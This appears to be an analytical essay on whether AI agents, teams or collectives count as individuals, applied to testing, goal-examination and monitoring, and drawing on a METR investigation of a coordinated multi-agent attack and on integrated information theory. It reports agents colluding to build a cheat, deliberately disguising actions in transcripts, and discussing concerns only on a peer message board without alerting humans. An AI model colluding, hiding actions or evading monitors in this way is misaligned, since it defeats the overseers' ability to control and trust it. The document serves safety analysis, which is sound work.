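Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down. All 11 agents that METR's analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. Because the group lost its coordinators and many other members together, nobody can tell which loss did more to end the attack.

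METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of messages and participants are therefore stronger evidence than the summaries of how the group worked.

Nobody has calculated φs, effective information (EI) or an individuality score for the incident, so supporters of the single-scale view would have to choose between the collective and its members without the score their view requires for that choice.

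### Answers to four practical questions

Most supporters of these theories do not discuss how companies should deploy agents. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, comes closest to the pluralist answer on goals, because he is interested in systems where at least two layers can usefully be seen as agents. Most of the other answers below are inferences from each view's rules.

| Question | Single-scale view | Pluralist view | Who gives this answer |
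|---|---|---|---|
| What to test before deployment | The level with the highest score | Every level that passes a chosen test | Both inferred |
| Whose goals to examine | The winning candidate's | Those of agents, teams and the organization | Kulveit for the pluralist answer; the other inferred |
| What to monitor | The winning candidate | Individual agents and group activity | Both inferred |
| How many individuals to count | Only candidates that do not overlap | A separate total for each level | Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) for the single-scale answer about consciousness; the rest inferred |

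#### What to test before deployment

A developer who follows the single-scale view must first find which level ranks highest. If it is the agent, she tests each agent, ideally with the kinds of messages it will receive in use, and if it is the organization, she tests the organization as a whole. No one can yet produce that ranking for a realistic system, and it could change when she adds an agent or upgrades the model.

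A pluralist developer tests agents both alone and together. The consulting experiments by Shen and colleagues support this choice, because they showed an ethics gap between organizations and single agents that nobody could have found by testing each agent alone. The gap was much smaller with the newer Claude model, so the value of a separate organizational test depends on the model.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not supposed to be a team, so a plan that covered only the official teams would have missed them. A developer could instead give several copies of an agent an impossible task and a possible way to communicate, then see what they do. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Each involves a relationship between agents, so testing one agent alone can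 show at most a tendency toward it.

Pluralists cannot test every possible group, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups. A practical approach would be to test only groups whose members share a communication channel, a memory or control of a resource. This restriction comes from safety engineering rather than from any of the scores, so it could miss a group that forms through a channel nobody knew about.

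#### Whose goals to examine

Agents in a group may pursue one goal while the group's activity serves another. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent's own goal was to pass its task, while the larger projects were aimed at a cheat that would work for many agents. These goals were usually compatible, but they conflicted when an agent had to risk failing its own task. The agents' instructions alone would not explain why some sacrificed their tasks for experiments, and the group's projects alone would not explain why others held back.

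Kulveit is working toward a formal theory of such cases. The higher layer need not be the more powerful one. A university's tea society may have aims of its own even though its members have far more influence over their lives than the society does. Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, wants a scale-free theory of agency, which would apply in the same way at many levels. He argues that such a theory has to include internal conflict, because the main obstacle to achieving a goal is often other goals. Neither proposal yet gives developers a way to measure what a team wants.

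*A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a firm made up entirely of AI agents. An observer could treat the firm as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a single decision-maker that maximizes some quantity. According to the essay, the same firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on which kind of agency the observer assumes. This is pluralism about concepts, because all three descriptions can apply to the whole firm. It does not by itself show that the firm and its members are separate agents.

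The single-scale view most naturally implies that a developer should examine only the goals of the highest-scoring candidate. This could simplify an investigation if that candidate controlled what the others did. But a high EI, φs or individuality score does not show what a system is trying to achieve, or whether it has goals at all. The developer would still need evidence from behaviour, which could reveal harmful aims in a lower-scoring candidate.

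#### What to monitor

The single-scale view suggests that a company should focus most of its monitoring on the level identified as best. If that level is the collective, the company might track how many projects are active and how new tools spread through the group. If it is the agents, the company might read their reasoning and record their actions.

In the Hugging Face incident, the individual transcripts and the message board each contained information that the other lacked. Agents often wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so a monitor reading individual transcripts could have caught it. The message board better showed how the agents divided the work and how new methods spread.

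The transcripts were not fully reliable either. About 7% contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, although METR found only obvious, small tests of this. Comparing the transcripts with the board helps check both. METR looked for the transcript behind each of 100 randomly sampled messages to help estimate how much activity its data covered.

Monitoring agents one at a time would also fail if a company relied on the agents to report trouble. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity elsewhere, and none of these agents did so. Some instead raised concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority. An agent can therefore object to another agent's actions without anyone outside the group hearing about it.

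Proposals for investigating AI incidents already involve more than one level. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask, among other things, whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether several instances colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. These questions concern the agent, the group and the weights, respectively. METR does not present them as support for pluralism, but an investigation limited to one level could not answer them all.

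The work is expensive. METR estimates that its six days on OpenAI's premises used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. A company could cut costs by watching group messages continuously and reading individual transcripts only when something unusual happens. Doing this to save money would not imply that the group was the only real individual.

#### How many individuals to count

The Hugging Face case contains two models, about 1,200 agents and perhaps one collective. A pluralist can report all three figures but should not add them. A supporter of the single-scale view could count either the 1,200 agents or the collective. She could also count a mixture of small teams and single agents if those had the highest scores and did not overlap.

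Counting the agents was difficult because the investigators were at first unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent. They traced messages back to transcripts and concluded that it usually did, although there were some cases of mistaken identity and one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents with identical tasks sometimes called one another exact duplicates, even though they had separate budgets and could make different choices.

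For most practical purposes, what to count depends on the decision being made. To estimate how much computing power the attack used, a researcher would count agents. To decide whether the attack was one security incident, she might count the collective. To trace a fault in training, she would count models. The single-scale view is most clearly useful for counting the conscious minds in a system, because IIT is meant for that.

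### Conventional computers in integrated information theory

Supporters of IIT conclude that conventional computers have almost no consciousness, however intelligently they behave. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems of logic units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. The computer reproduces each system's function exactly but, according to IIT, not its experience.

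*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one such pair, a system of four logic gates and a computer of 117 gates that can simulate it. The four-gate system forms a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Small subsets of the computer's gates have some integrated information, but their causal structures are trivial and would be the same whatever system the computer simulated.

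High group performance does not change this conclusion, because IIT's criterion is integration among physical units, not good answers. Suppose a team of AI agents improves from 50% to 95% on a set of hard problems while running on the same conventional hardware. The team has changed what the hardware computes, but Findlay and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on the function that the computer simulates. The conclusion would also hold if the team outperformed every single agent.

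*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three systems of three units each that give the same outputs for the same inputs and pass through the same sequence of overall states. The systems still divide into different complexes because their units are connected differently.

All three systems in this example are deterministic, so they would score zero under the newer formula for φs, which includes Mayner and colleagues' requirement for intrinsic differentiation, and none would contain a complex. The argument that function and consciousness can differ would therefore need examples with some noise. The result for conventional computers would probably still be at least as negative, because engineers design digital circuits to be highly predictable. If a circuit's next state were 99.9999% certain, its φs could not exceed about 0.0000014.

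For AI organizations, these results suggest that agents and teams are the wrong places to look for consciousness. A large model may run across several chips, and one chip may process requests from many agents. The boundaries between agents are therefore in software and need not match any in the hardware. On IIT, the number of conscious individuals in the Hugging Face incident would depend on tiny complexes in the servers, not on whether there were 1,200 agents or one collective. This is an inference from the results for simple computers, since nobody has calculated φs for a data centre.

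Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, also deny that a group of conscious individuals is itself conscious. They say that a digital computer, even one that faithfully simulated a human brain, would experience "next to nothing". Tiny complexes in its circuits could still have some experience, but none would have the experience of the person whose brain the computer simulated.

IIT does not rule out artificial consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that silicon hardware with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* calls IIT potentially more liberal about machines than its best-known rivals, because IIT allows some current AI systems to be slightly conscious and suggests that engineers could build highly conscious ones. This is compatible with what IIT's supporters say about ordinary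 computers, because in IIT the level of consciousness depends on the hardware, not on how intelligent the program is.

Many functionalists think that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes a position between this view and IIT. It requires that a system's own causes and effects, not an observer's labels, determine which states matter. Whether a stored-program computer meets this condition depends on how both its hardware and its software are organized. On this view, an agent or team might qualify even if IIT would reject it, but good performance alone would not be enough.

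IIT's supporters also extend the theory to causation. *Only what exists can cause* argues that a computer that does not exist as an entity cannot cause anything. On a literal reading, neither the agents nor their collective caused the attack on Hugging Face, which would be awkward for safety work. But cutting off an agent's access still prevents some actions, and removing a shared channel still makes coordination harder. A safety team needs causation in this interventionist sense, and can use it to decide what to monitor even if it accepts IIT's account of consciousness.

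### When levels give different verdicts

The main risk of examining only one level is that harm at another can go unnoticed. Tests of single agents can miss a problem in an organization, and tests of an organization can miss a problem in one of its agents. When Pappu and colleagues told one member of a team to sabotage a ranking, the other members' compromises limited the damage. A developer who looked only at the team's ranking might have thought the sabotage minor, but the same member could do more harm in a job where no one corrected its work.

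A supporter of the single-scale view can reply that the winning level is not meant as a guide to where to look for harm. IIT already allows scientists to study extrinsic entities at several levels, and a company could do the same. This is reasonable, but it gives up most of the view's practical content. The developer would run the same tests as a pluralist, and they would disagree only about which of the tested entities were real individuals. Designing a system around one scale would not easily avoid the problem either, because even in the systems Jansma and Hoel built to have one emergent scale, the microscale kept most of the causal contribution.

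Pluralists instead have to decide what to do if the agent passes and the team fails. The most cautious rule is to stop deployment if any level fails. But if a company tests five levels, and each test has an independent 5% chance of failing a safe system, it would reject about 23% of safe systems. If it had six agents and tested all 63 possible groups in the same way, it would reject about 96%. Overlapping groups would tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but the company should still expect more false alarms as it tests more groups.

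Another rule is to match the test to the decision. A company could use an agent's own results to decide whether to give it access to customers' data, and the team's results to decide whether its members may talk freely to one another. If the agent passed and the team failed, the company could deploy the agent alone. This would work only if the agent stayed alone, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too, so the company would also have to test what the agent does when it unexpectedly finds other agents.
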